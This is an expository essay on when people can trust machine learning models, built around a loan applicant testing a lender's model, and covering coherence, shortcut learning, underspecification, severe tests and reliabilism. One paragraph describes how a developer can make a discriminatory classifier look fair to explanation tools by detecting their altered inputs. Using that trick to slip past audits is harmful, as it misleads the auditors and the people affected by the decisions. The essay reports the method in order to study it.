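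Here Y is the real outcome, such as repayment, and C is a set of other variables. The plot replaces the real averages on the right with the model's predictions and uses all the model's other inputs as C. According to Zhao and Hastie, reading the plot as a real effect requires a model that predicts well, someone who knows enough about the causes to check that C is suitable, and a way to display the results, such as the plot itself.

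The set C is suitable if it meets Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts. First, X must not affect anything in C. Income fails this test if C includes savings, because income affects repayment partly through savings. Second, C must block every route by which a common cause could link X to the outcome. If good health helps people earn more and repay, and nothing on the form captures health, the plot will probably show too large an effect of income.

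Zhao and Hastie applied these requirements to air pollution and house prices in the Boston data. They assumed that pollution didn't affect the other inputs, such as crime and the size of homes, and that those inputs accounted for every common cause of pollution and prices. Plots from three kinds of model then suggested that pollution made little difference to prices up to a certain level, beyond which prices dropped. They don't claim that pollution caused the drop, because some common cause might be missing from the data. They regard such plots as a source of hypotheses to check with an experiment or a carefully designed study. The results can also depend on the model. In data on cars, some methods linked slower acceleration to higher fuel economy and others to lower, with the other inputs held fixed.

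Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when changing an input reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. They consider the average change in the output when a tester switches a yes-or-no input from "no" to "yes" in every case. They prove that this average differs from zero for direct causes, and only for them, if four conditions hold:

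- The model gives exactly the right probabilities for the data.
- The data contain no coincidences that hide a causal link, such as two opposite effects that cancel out.
- No relevant variable is missing.
- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

The last condition is often easy to check, since people usually know what happened before the outcome. The first can hold only approximately for a real model, and the third is rarely true. The effect of a missing cause depends on how it is connected to the inputs. Some missing causes have a proxy on the form. Nadia's postcode, for example, may be a proxy for job insecurity. Cheng and colleagues accept proxies as suitable substitutes, though these may be good enough only for prediction, not for advice. The researchers conclude that if a missing cause has no connection with any input, the model's responses can't be interpreted causally.

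The paper suggests that when two models are equally accurate but respond to different inputs, experts could use these results to choose the one that better fits what they know. This is reasonable, but the proof can't support both models. If both had the same inputs available and gave exactly the right probabilities, they would respond to those inputs in the same way. The difference shows that at least one of them doesn't give exactly the right probabilities, and background knowledge can suggest which.

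### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about, as Buijsman and Durán (2024) explain in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than the complexity of a model's inner workings, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from the model.

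One of Sullivan's examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if more than 70% of their neighbours belong to another group. Neighbourhoods in the model end up segregated wherever people start. It doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a draughtboard or a computer. To learn why real cities are segregated, researchers need evidence that real people move for this reason. Sullivan thinks the same applies to a neural network that classifies moles from photographs. Strong evidence links a mole's appearance to whether it is cancerous, so the link uncertainty is low, and the network can help people understand the disease even though they can't follow its calculations.

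Räz and the philosopher Claus Beisbart reply that the comparison leaves out an important difference. Everyone knows the rule Schelling's model follows because he wrote it, but nobody wrote the mole classifier's rule. Evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer doesn't show which aspects of appearance the network uses. Suppose doctors had tended to place a ruler beside suspicious moles in photographs. A network that relied on rulers might score well on those photographs, though the medical evidence connecting appearance with cancer would be just as strong.

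Tests that change the inputs can supply some of what is missing. If someone edits the ruler out of many photographs and the classifications stay the same, the network probably isn't relying on it. A user needs such tests to learn what the model responds to, and scientific evidence to learn whether those things matter. In their reply, Räz and Beisbart also hold that understanding a disease in the strong sense requires an explanation of it, which a network that predicts illness may not provide. They allow that the network could give people a weaker kind of understanding, for example by revealing correlations they didn't know about. Buijsman agrees with their criticisms, and adds that accurate predictions don't guarantee a good explanation.

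Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger have tried to use coherence to reduce link uncertainty. They think a model's agreement with background knowledge can sometimes support the conclusion that it represents the world accurately. They discuss a machine learning model of the rise in global temperatures over the past century. The model predicts a different course for temperatures when it leaves out human activity, and so does a simple equation based on the physics of the Earth's energy balance. Buijsman and Durán doubt that the model adds a new explanation, because the equation already provided one, and it is unclear whether researchers could have reduced the link uncertainty enough without the equation.

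Comparing the user's picture with what is known about the world works best where people already know the causes, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover new causes this way. It matters less to someone who only wants good predictions. A dermatologist may know which features of a mole matter and be able to test whether a network uses them, yet be unable to weigh them as accurately as the network does.

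## How much does agreement say about whether the outputs are right?

If Nadia's picture of the loan model agrees with what she knows about borrowers, that is some evidence that the model's outputs are right. The evidence is weaker the more often a bad model would show the same agreement, and if most bad models would, she has learned very little.

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. Let R mean that the model is reliable, for example that at least 95% of its decisions about applicants like Nadia are right. Let C mean that her picture of the model is coherent with her background knowledge. Then

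$$P(R\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(C\mid R)\,P(R)+P(C\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

Suppose that 70 of every 100 lenders' models are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones, or 63, look coherent. If 60% of the 30 unreliable models also look coherent, that adds 18. So 63 of the 81 models that look coherent are reliable, and Nadia's tests have raised the probability that the model is reliable from 0.70 to only 0.78. If just 10% of the unreliable models look coherent, the probability is 63 out of 66, or 0.95.

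| Share of unreliable models that look coherent | Probability that the model is reliable if Nadia finds agreement | Probability if she finds a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, a conflict changes the probability far more than agreement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* similarly argues that signs of incoherence in our beliefs are often a good reason to reconsider them, even if coherence is a poor sign of truth.

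These figures are invented, and Nadia can't easily find the real ones. But she can ask what would make bad models more or less likely to pass her tests. Philosophers have long studied a similar question about witnesses.

### Witnesses who agree

Coherentism is the theory that a person's beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. One obvious objection is that a good novel also fits together, perhaps better than reality does, as Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in 1985, argued that if enough witnesses independently tell the same story, the only explanation left is that the story is true. C. I. Lewis had used the same example in 1946, but he thought that each witness also needed at least a little credibility of their own, which BonJour thought was unnecessary.

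Olsson shows that Lewis was right, at least on the usual definition of independence. Let A be the claim that John robbed a bank, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that he did. The witnesses are independent if, once it is settled whether John did it, one report makes the other no more or less likely. A witness with no credibility is just as likely to accuse John if he is innocent as if he is guilty. It follows that

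$$P(E_1,E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid A)\,P(E_2\mid A)=P(E_1\mid \text{not }A)\,P(E_2\mid \text{not }A)=P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{not }A)$$

The two reports together are equally likely whether John is guilty or innocent, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the probability that he did it, and neither would reports from a thousand such witnesses.

A sensible result in one of Nadia's tests is evidence that the model is reliable if a reliable model is more likely than an unreliable one to give that result. Nearly every lender's model, reliable or not, probably favours higher incomes, so her income test provides very weak evidence, and repeating it for ten other applicants wouldn't add much.

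Passing several somewhat credible tests can be stronger evidence of reliability than passing one. Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of being reliable before testing, and that a reliable model passes each of three tests 90% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all three has a 0.89 probability of being reliable. But if every model that passes one test also passes the others, the probability is only 0.78, the same as after one test.

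Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's beliefs now fit together better, but they include one more that could be false, so the probability that they are all true should be lower. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this calculation leaves out the evidence for the new belief. When that evidence is included, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than the original.

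Klein and Warfield's objection still applies to explanations that come without evidence. The effect of Nadia's postcode surprised her, but she could explain it by supposing that many people in her district have insecure jobs. If she has checked this against the local employment figures, she has some reason to think better of the model. Without evidence, the explanation makes her picture more coherent but gives her no more reason to trust the outputs.

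A more general problem comes from Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They ask whether any measure of coherence could guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. They assume that the witnesses are independent and all equally credible. Let x be how often a witness makes a report when it is false, divided by how often they make it when it is true. A witness's reliability is 1 − x, so it is zero for someone who pays no attention to the facts. For three reports, the probability that all are true is

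$$P(\text{all true}\mid\text{reports})=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3}$$

where aᵢ is the probability, before anyone reports anything, that exactly i of the three claims are false. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of claims.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true, before the reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
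| All three true, after reports from witnesses with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All three true, after reports from witnesses with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Good witnesses seldom make more than one mistake, so the main risk with them is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. Poorer witnesses could easily make two mistakes, which counts against set B. A measure that ranks A as more coherent is therefore wrong for good witnesses, and one that ranks B as more coherent is wrong for poor ones.

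This theorem is about sets of reports, not AI models, but it should make Nadia cautious about comparing lenders. A model that fits her beliefs slightly better than another lender's isn't necessarily more likely to be reliable. Whether it is could depend on how good her tests are.

Coherence could still be a useful sign of truth without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, on nearly all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) defends a different kind of coherence, based on how well beliefs explain one another, and argues that the results against BonJour don't apply to it. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) proposes a new measure and argues that coherence is probably the best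 available guide to truth when people lack more direct evidence. Nadia lacks such evidence because she has no record of the model's past decisions. Her calculation requires only that reliable models look coherent more often than unreliable ones.

### What breaks independence

Lewis pointed out that if agreement counted as evidence however it came about, liars could create evidence for their story by agreeing on it beforehand. Olsson adds that when witnesses influence each other slightly, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts. In Nadia's case, the influence can come from her own choice of tests, from the developer or from the data.

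Suppose every unreliable model handles exactly one of the loan form's five inputs badly. If Nadia picks two inputs at random and tests them thoroughly, she will miss the bad one 60% of the time. But people tend to try cases where they expect a yes, so she will probably start with income and debt, whose effects she is surest about. The lender has probably checked those inputs too, for the same reason. If the remaining faults always involve the other three inputs, every unreliable model will pass her tests.

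The developer may also have chosen the model because it looks coherent. If developers run the same tests as Nadia on all 100 models and release only the 81 that look coherent, every model she meets will pass, including the 18 unreliable ones. The developers' tests have already raised the probability that a model is reliable to 0.78, and her repeating them doesn't raise it further. It would be worse if the developers adjusted the failing models until they looked coherent, without making them more accurate. All 100 models would then pass, but only 70 would be reliable.

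Finally, a model can learn people's beliefs from its data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The program's answers might have agreed with a dermatologist's partly because other doctors' opinions were visible in the pictures.

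A lender's model could do the same if it learned from loan officers' decisions rather than from whether borrowers repaid. If the officers distrusted people who often change jobs, the model would learn to refuse them. Nadia might share the officers' belief and conclude that the model makes sense, even if the belief is false. Olsson cites Alvin Goldman's demonstration that a witness who merely copies another doesn't make what they both say any more probable.

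### How bad models pass

A model that relies on a shortcut can look sensible as long as the shortcut works. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment with real chest X-rays and their original diagnoses, selected so that the disease always went together with a particular way of taking the X-ray. The trained model was right on 97.9% of new images with the same pattern, but on only about 40% when the researchers broke the pattern. The experiment shows that a doctor could watch a model give correct answers to thousands of cases without learning that it had barely used the signs of disease. Because the researchers created the link deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such failures happen in hospitals.

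Changing the inputs can reveal a shortcut, but only if someone thinks to change the cue the model is using. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several known shortcuts in medical images, such as chest drains and the markers that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. It also cites evidence that neural networks can use cues that people don't notice and so can't deliberately change.

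Finding a suspicious cue inside a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it as a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model that processes images of tissue. The source hospital could be identified from UNI's internal representation of an image with a score of 0.948, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After Zhang removed most of the hospital information, that score fell to 0.579, but the score for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease predictions evidently depended little on the information removed. To find out whether a model relies on a cue, the survey recommends changing the cue while preserving the medical content, which is Nadia's method applied to images.

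Bad models can also pass because the data don't settle which model is right. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification: the same training process could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test cases but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about

$$\beta-\frac{1}{D}$$

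where β is the number of people whom each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Suppose one forecast uses β = 0.3 and D = 10, and another uses β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well, with infections doubling about every three and a half days. But in the first forecast, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second it is less than 5%. An expert who raised β or D in either forecast would see a larger epidemic, as expected. Both would look coherent, although at least one must be badly wrong.

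D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a neural network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. The versions differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. So if a hospital tests one version and then installs a retrained one, the earlier results may not hold for new kinds of images.

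Changing inputs can sometimes reveal differences between models that accuracy scores miss. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then changed single words, comparing "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The models' similarity scores varied by profession, and this variation followed the share of women in each profession much more closely in some versions than in others, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7.

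Tests of direction can also miss a badly placed cutoff. Suppose two lenders calculate the same sensible score, but one approves applicants who score above 50 and the other only those above 70. If nearly everyone between 50 and 70 would repay, the stricter lender is wrong about almost all of them. The tests won't reveal this, because raising an applicant's income or cutting their debts has the same effect on both lenders' scores. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) similarly warns that medical models can rank patients well and still lead to poor decisions.

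Some systems pass because somebody designed them to. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can hide discrimination from LIME and another popular explanation program. These programs' altered inputs often look unlike real cases, so the developer can build a system that discriminates against real people but gives harmless-looking answers to the altered inputs. The researchers used data on reoffending to build a racist classifier that looked fair in both programs' explanations.

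Nadia would be harder to fool in this way if she tested realistic applications. But she can't tell from the website whether the eligibility checker runs the same model that decides real applications. If it doesn't, she could understand the checker perfectly and still predict the lender's decisions poorly.

### When the user's knowledge is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that Nadia's background knowledge is right. Suppose she is only 80% sure that frequent job changes make people more likely to default. A reliable model agrees with her 90% of the time if the belief is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An unreliable model agrees 60% of the time either way. The prior probability that the model is reliable is still 0.70 and doesn't depend on whether her belief is true.

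| | Probability that the model is reliable | Probability that Nadia's belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After the model agrees with her | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| After the model disagrees with her | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Disagreement lowers her confidence in both her belief and the model, but here it lowers her confidence in the belief more. Agreement is also weaker evidence of reliability than when she was certain of her belief, since it raises the probability that the model is reliable to 0.74 rather than 0.78.

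Experts can be wrong too. In 1980, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A model that predicted ulcers from a bacterial infection would have seemed wrong to them, but bacteria do cause many ulcers.

Sometimes the user's knowledge is true but incomplete, as when doctors knew that asthma is dangerous but not that asthma patients with pneumonia had received intensive care. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a hospital's identity can be linked to how ill its patients are and why other doctors referred them there. A model that responds to the hospital may therefore be using real medical information, at least while referrals follow the same pattern. A cue that people can't see in an X-ray could be a shortcut or a sign of disease that radiologists haven't learned to recognise.

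When Nadia disagrees with the model, she needs independent evidence about the disputed belief, such as published default rates for people who change jobs. Otherwise she could treat every agreement as a success for the model and every disagreement as a discovery about borrowers, and no result would count against the model.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. She calls a test severe if it would probably have done so. In Nadia's original calculation, 60% of unreliable models pass the test, so it is not severe. A test that only 10% of them pass would be much more severe, provided that reliable models usually pass it.

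David Watson applies this principle to explanations of AI outputs. An explanation that says income caused a refusal is a causal claim, so he thinks researchers should test it like any other scientific claim. He complains that the most popular explanation programs don't estimate how often they wrongly identify an input as making a difference or miss one that did. Mayo judges a test by error rates like these, without starting from a probability such as Nadia's 0.70. Watson thinks severity can work with or without a starting probability. Being able to do without one helps Nadia, because she has no good basis for choosing it.

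Passing a severe test supports only the claim being tested. If a test would almost certainly detect any use of race, passing it is strong evidence that a lending model ignores race, but the model could still be wrong about who will repay.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a demanding input test. The researchers built a program that edits a real chest X-ray to add one finding, such as fluid in the lungs or a hernia, while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy much the same. They checked a model's score for the added finding and also its scores for findings they hadn't added. The second check is needed because a model that only detected that the patient looked ill would correctly raise its pneumonia score when pneumonia was added to a normal X-ray, but would wrongly raise its scores for other findings too.

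In all four existing models tested, adding one finding to X-rays that had originally shown no disease changed the scores for all the others. When the program added a lung mass, even the least affected model, Ark+, raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. A doctor who ran only the easy test could have found all these models coherent.

Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, and the program added the right finding 89% to 99% of the time for the six findings used in the tests. But for most findings, it also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images, so some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart were probably correct. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may have left traces that people can't see. A model could respond to those traces without using the added disease as a shortcut.

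They then trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. This mostly removed the unwanted changes in its scores, but the model now tended to miss a finding when another was present. It detected five of the six findings better than a model trained only on the real images when both were tested on data from outside the training set. This suggests that the behaviour that had looked odd to doctors in the test was a fault that affected accuracy.

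Nadia can apply the same idea to the loan model. She suspects that it uses her postcode as a crude substitute for job security. If so, it should also penalise people in her district who have held the same job for 20 years. She could enter 20 realistic applicants with long-held jobs and change only their postcodes. Before starting, she would write down that more than one changed decision would count against the model. She would also need to choose applicants whom the model only just approves. Applicants with very high incomes might be approved whatever their postcode, so the model could pass even if it gave postcode a lot of weight.

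An auditor who could train models could measure how severe Nadia's test is by building 50 models that misuse postcodes and 50 that don't, then running the test on all of them. If 5 of the faulty models and 45 of the sound ones passed, the test would have the 10% and 90% pass rates that made agreement strong evidence in the original calculation. Those rates would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so a model that relied on some other shortcut could still pass.

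## Is a record of accuracy enough to justify trust?

Nadia has to test the loan model because she has no record of its past decisions. Suppose the lender published one showing that the model had been right about 95% of applicants like her. Several philosophers think she could then rely on it without knowing how it works. Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI* that doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines in this way.

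### Reliable processes

This view is based on process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but only a reliable one gives us reason to expect the next cup to be good too.

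In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four kinds of evidence that it does.

| Kind of evidence | What it involves | In the loan case |
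|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program does its calculations correctly, and comparing its results with measurements | The website runs the model without errors, and the people it approves repay |
| Robustness analysis | Checking that models built in different ways give the same result | Other lending models approve the same applicants |
| History of successes and failures | Looking at how well the same techniques have worked before | Similar models have worked for other lenders |
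| Expert knowledge | Relying on specialists to choose sound assumptions and judge whether results are in the expected range | Credit specialists find the decisions plausible |

Of these kinds of evidence, only validation is a record of the model's own accuracy. The last kind is similar to Nadia's comparison of the model with what she knows, and Durán and Formanek consider it weak on its own.

*Beyond transparency* (2025), a later statement of the theory, treats reliability as a tendency to give true outputs, not merely a good record. For example, a model that approved every loan applicant during an economic boom could have an excellent record because nearly everyone repaid, even if it had no tendency to spot bad borrowers.

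Agreement between simulations can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that followed populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which Durán and Formanek take as good reason to believe the timing. But both started from exactly the same conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have made both wrong.

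Durán and Formanek accept that each source of evidence must itself be reliable, and that they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, add that people usually have only some of the relevant evidence and may give it too much weight. In their example of how outside criticism can help, an AI system suggested the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the suggestion agreed to be cautious about giving it to those patients. To raise this concern, the critics needed to know what the drug does, but not how the system had found it.

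### The alien device

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that people can trust an AI system appropriately without being able to explain it. Some kinds of trust plausibly require an explanation, but he thinks these are the wrong kinds to have in AI.

Baron describes different kinds of trust in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview on the radio programme Philosopher's Zone. Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may expect the friend to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and so needs to understand why the friend acts. Baron thinks that current AI systems have no such motives. More moderate kinds of trust include relying on something without constantly questioning it, and giving it authority to make certain decisions, as people do when they grant a lawyer power of attorney. He thinks a good record is enough for these. If someone found an alien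 device in a field and it kept recommending recipes they liked, they could reasonably rely on it even if nobody could ever explain it.

The example is convincing partly because the finder can taste every recipe. Mistakes do little harm and are quickly discovered, unlike mistakes about loans. But Baron also asks for more than a high score. A medical system, for example, has to be accurate for varied patients in different countries. He accepts that explanations make it easier to rely on a system, and that people may need them to challenge a decision.

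Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that it is inappropriate to trust these systems because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron, arguing that when there is sound evidence from past performance, the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan believes.

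The answer depends largely on what makes something worthy of trust. If it is the ability to do a job, opacity makes that ability harder to check but doesn't reduce it. The alien device would recommend the same recipes if someone found its blueprints. Opacity matters more if being worthy of trust also requires someone to answer for mistakes. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of an opaque system, which would be a problem for science because scientists have to trust one another. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees, saying Koskinen overlooks how opaque people are too. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly why a shadow looks suspicious, yet still take responsibility for the diagnosis.

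A different objection is that past performance may not be sound evidence. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone cannot justify scientists in relying on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) also defends requiring explanations. One reason to agree is that a record supports a prediction only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. For example, a pneumonia model that is accurate at a hospital where asthma patients go straight to intensive care could be dangerous at a hospital where they don't. But a doctor who had learned from input tests that the model responds to asthma could foresee this danger without an explanation of the model's inner workings.

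### What trust in people adds

Durán and Pozzi define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers have variously identified as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients rely on a doctor's training, but they also expect the doctor to act in their interest, and may feel betrayed if the doctor doesn't. People also rely on light bulbs, but have no reason to feel betrayed when one fails. Some philosophers conclude that trusting an AI system is a category mistake. Others treat trust as a rational estimate of how likely something is to perform as expected, though critics reply that this is just reliance.

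Nadia can decide whether to act on the model's outputs without settling this dispute, because she only needs well-founded reliance. The extra factor matters when she thinks about the lender, which could have a model that predicts defaults perfectly and use the predictions to find people who would pay high charges.

Good reasons to trust a model's output don't always justify acting on it. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced someone because of the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights, however accurate the network was. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* similarly argues that when using a model requires moral justification, people have to use its outputs within sound human procedures.

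Durán and Pozzi are willing to call this network reliable, but that seems too generous. If the photographs of criminals came from a different source from the others, the network could have learned to recognise the source. Photographing the same people in both styles is a kind of input test that would help to reveal this.

### Trust in a contract

Shen makes a stronger claim, which is that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, while being able to see inside is neither. He begins by treating an AI model as a tool without motives, so that trusting it is only a matter of what it will do. Trust is then always trust that the model will meet some contract. The contract specifies the cases it covers, what to measure and what counts as success. An example is "at least 95% of next year's decisions will be right". If f is the model, C the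 contract and B the available evidence about the model's behaviour, the user wants to know

$$P(f \text{ meets } C \mid B)$$

Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. Nadia has one when she sees a higher income turn a refusal into an approval and concludes that the model responds to income. Other certificates come from accuracy tests or from mathematical proofs about a model's design.

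He then distinguishes four levels of access to a model. People may not know it exists, may know of it but have little ability to run it, may be able to run it whenever they like, or may also be able to see how it works. Whether a model meets its contract depends on its behaviour, which someone at the third level can observe on any case. Shen concludes that this level is sufficient and that people don't need to see how the model works.

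But running a model doesn't show whether its outputs are correct. Suppose Nadia could run the loan model a million times. She would get the same million outputs whether the people it refuses would all have repaid or would all have defaulted, so she couldn't tell which is true from the outputs alone. Shen's contracts include data for measuring success, and to measure accuracy those data must contain the correct answers. He acknowledges that when people lack suitable data, they have to infer how the model will behave from less direct evidence. Whether running the model is enough therefore depends on the contract.

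| Contract | Is running the model enough to check it? |
|---|---|
| Changing only an applicant's race never changes the decision | Yes, although there may be too many combinations to try |
| A higher income never turns an approval into a refusal | Yes, with the same difficulty |
| At least 95% of the people approved will repay | No, the lender also needs repayment records |
| At least 95% of the people refused would have defaulted | No, and ordinary repayment records don't help |

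Shen also argues that seeing inside a model isn't enough without running it. He allows that reading a very simple program may be enough, but compares trusting a complex one after only reading it to approving a drug on theory, without a trial. This is a good reason to want evidence of how a model behaves, but the person who trusts the model doesn't have to be the one who runs it. Shen mentions heart patients who gradually learn to trust their pacemakers. They can't test the device on heart rhythms of their choosing, so they depend on other people's tests and their own experience.

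He also cites a theorem that no general method can answer every question about what programs will do. This argument is weaker for most neural networks, which perform a fixed number of calculations on a limited range of inputs. Mathematicians can sometimes prove, without trying every input, that such a network will behave in a certain way.

### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also hold that trust is always trust in a contract. They call trust warranted if the model's ability to meet the contract causes it. Their test, which resembles Woodward's definition of a cause, is to make the model better or worse and see whether the user's trust changes. If people trust a system because of its attractive screen, their trust will stay the same when someone secretly damages the model behind it. Their trust is therefore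 unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good.

They identify two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding the model's reasoning and finding that it matches the user's idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. For an AI model, this evidence may be an expert's assessment, results on a set of test cases or performance in use. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. The test cases must resemble the cases in which people will rely on the model, their recorded answers must be right, and the score must measure what the contract promises.

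Nadia's picture shares something with both sources. Her evidence is the model's behaviour, but she compares it with her beliefs about what ought to matter instead of counting correct answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a belief that a text model shouldn't base its decisions on the number of commas. A user can test this by adding and removing commas. But input tests don't show how a model calculates its output, because two models could calculate very differently and still respond in the same way to every input. Such tests can therefore support intrinsic trust only when the user's expectations are about which inputs matter and how they affect the output, not about the steps in between.

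Their test of warranted trust also applies to Nadia. If the lender secretly installed a model that penalised high incomes, her tests would reveal the change and she would trust the model less. If the lender instead raised the cutoff too far, her tests of direction could miss the change, leaving her just as confident. Her trust would be warranted for a contract about the direction of income's effect, but much less so for one about accuracy. A record that included refusals would reveal the bad cutoff.

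### When an explanation justifies less checking

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. An experienced doctor who rarely checks a medical system because she knows its error patterns has justified trust in it, but a naive colleague who rarely checks it because it is easy to use does not. They add that even trust caused by a model's quality can be too strong or too weak, so Jacovi and colleagues' test doesn't determine how much checking is appropriate.

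On this account, an explanation adds to justified trust only if it gives the user good reason to believe that the system is reliable and that belief leads the user to check it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do either for someone like a doctor. Explaining an output doesn't make the system more accurate, and a doctor who uses explanations to examine suspicious outputs is monitoring the system more.

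They think explanations can make the doctor and the system more reliable as a pair by helping the doctor catch some of the system's errors. This could give patients more reason to trust the pair. Patients can then trust the system as the doctor uses it only because the doctor doesn't trust it completely, which seems paradoxical.

Ferrario and Loi are right that understanding a model doesn't show how accurate it is, but that understanding can help people decide what to check. Suppose a loan officer reads all 200 refusals each week. She changes the inputs and discovers that the model doesn't use savings, so she now monitors it less, reading only the 30 refusals of people with large savings. She still needs evidence that the other 170 refusals are usually right, which her tests can't provide.

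### When the process behind the record changes

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way economists used models fitted to past data to forecast the effects of a new government policy. He pointed out that the patterns in the data depended on what people expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations, which would then change the patterns.

Suppose that unemployment u depends on inflation π and on the inflation that people expect, πᵉ, all in per cent:

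$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi-\pi^e)$$

For years, inflation varies around 2% and people expect 2%. The data then fit the simpler rule u = 6 − 0.5π, and a forecasting model that learns this rule builds up an excellent record. The government asks what would happen if it kept inflation at 6%, and the model predicts 3% unemployment. But once people expect 6% inflation, the first equation gives 5% unemployment, the same as before the policy. The model had been accurate partly because people expected 2% inflation, and the policy changed that expectation.

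An economist who tested the model by changing its inputs might not avoid this problem. Both before and after the policy, raising the inflation input from 2% to 6% would lower predicted unemployment from 5% to 3%. This result describes the model correctly, but the model has stayed the same while the world has changed. An economist who believed that higher inflation permanently lowers unemployment would find the result reasonable. Someone who knew about expectations would notice that the model has no input for them, and could foresee the failure. The tests show what the model's predictions depend on, but judging whether inflation will remain a good guide to unemployment under the new policy requires background causal knowledge.

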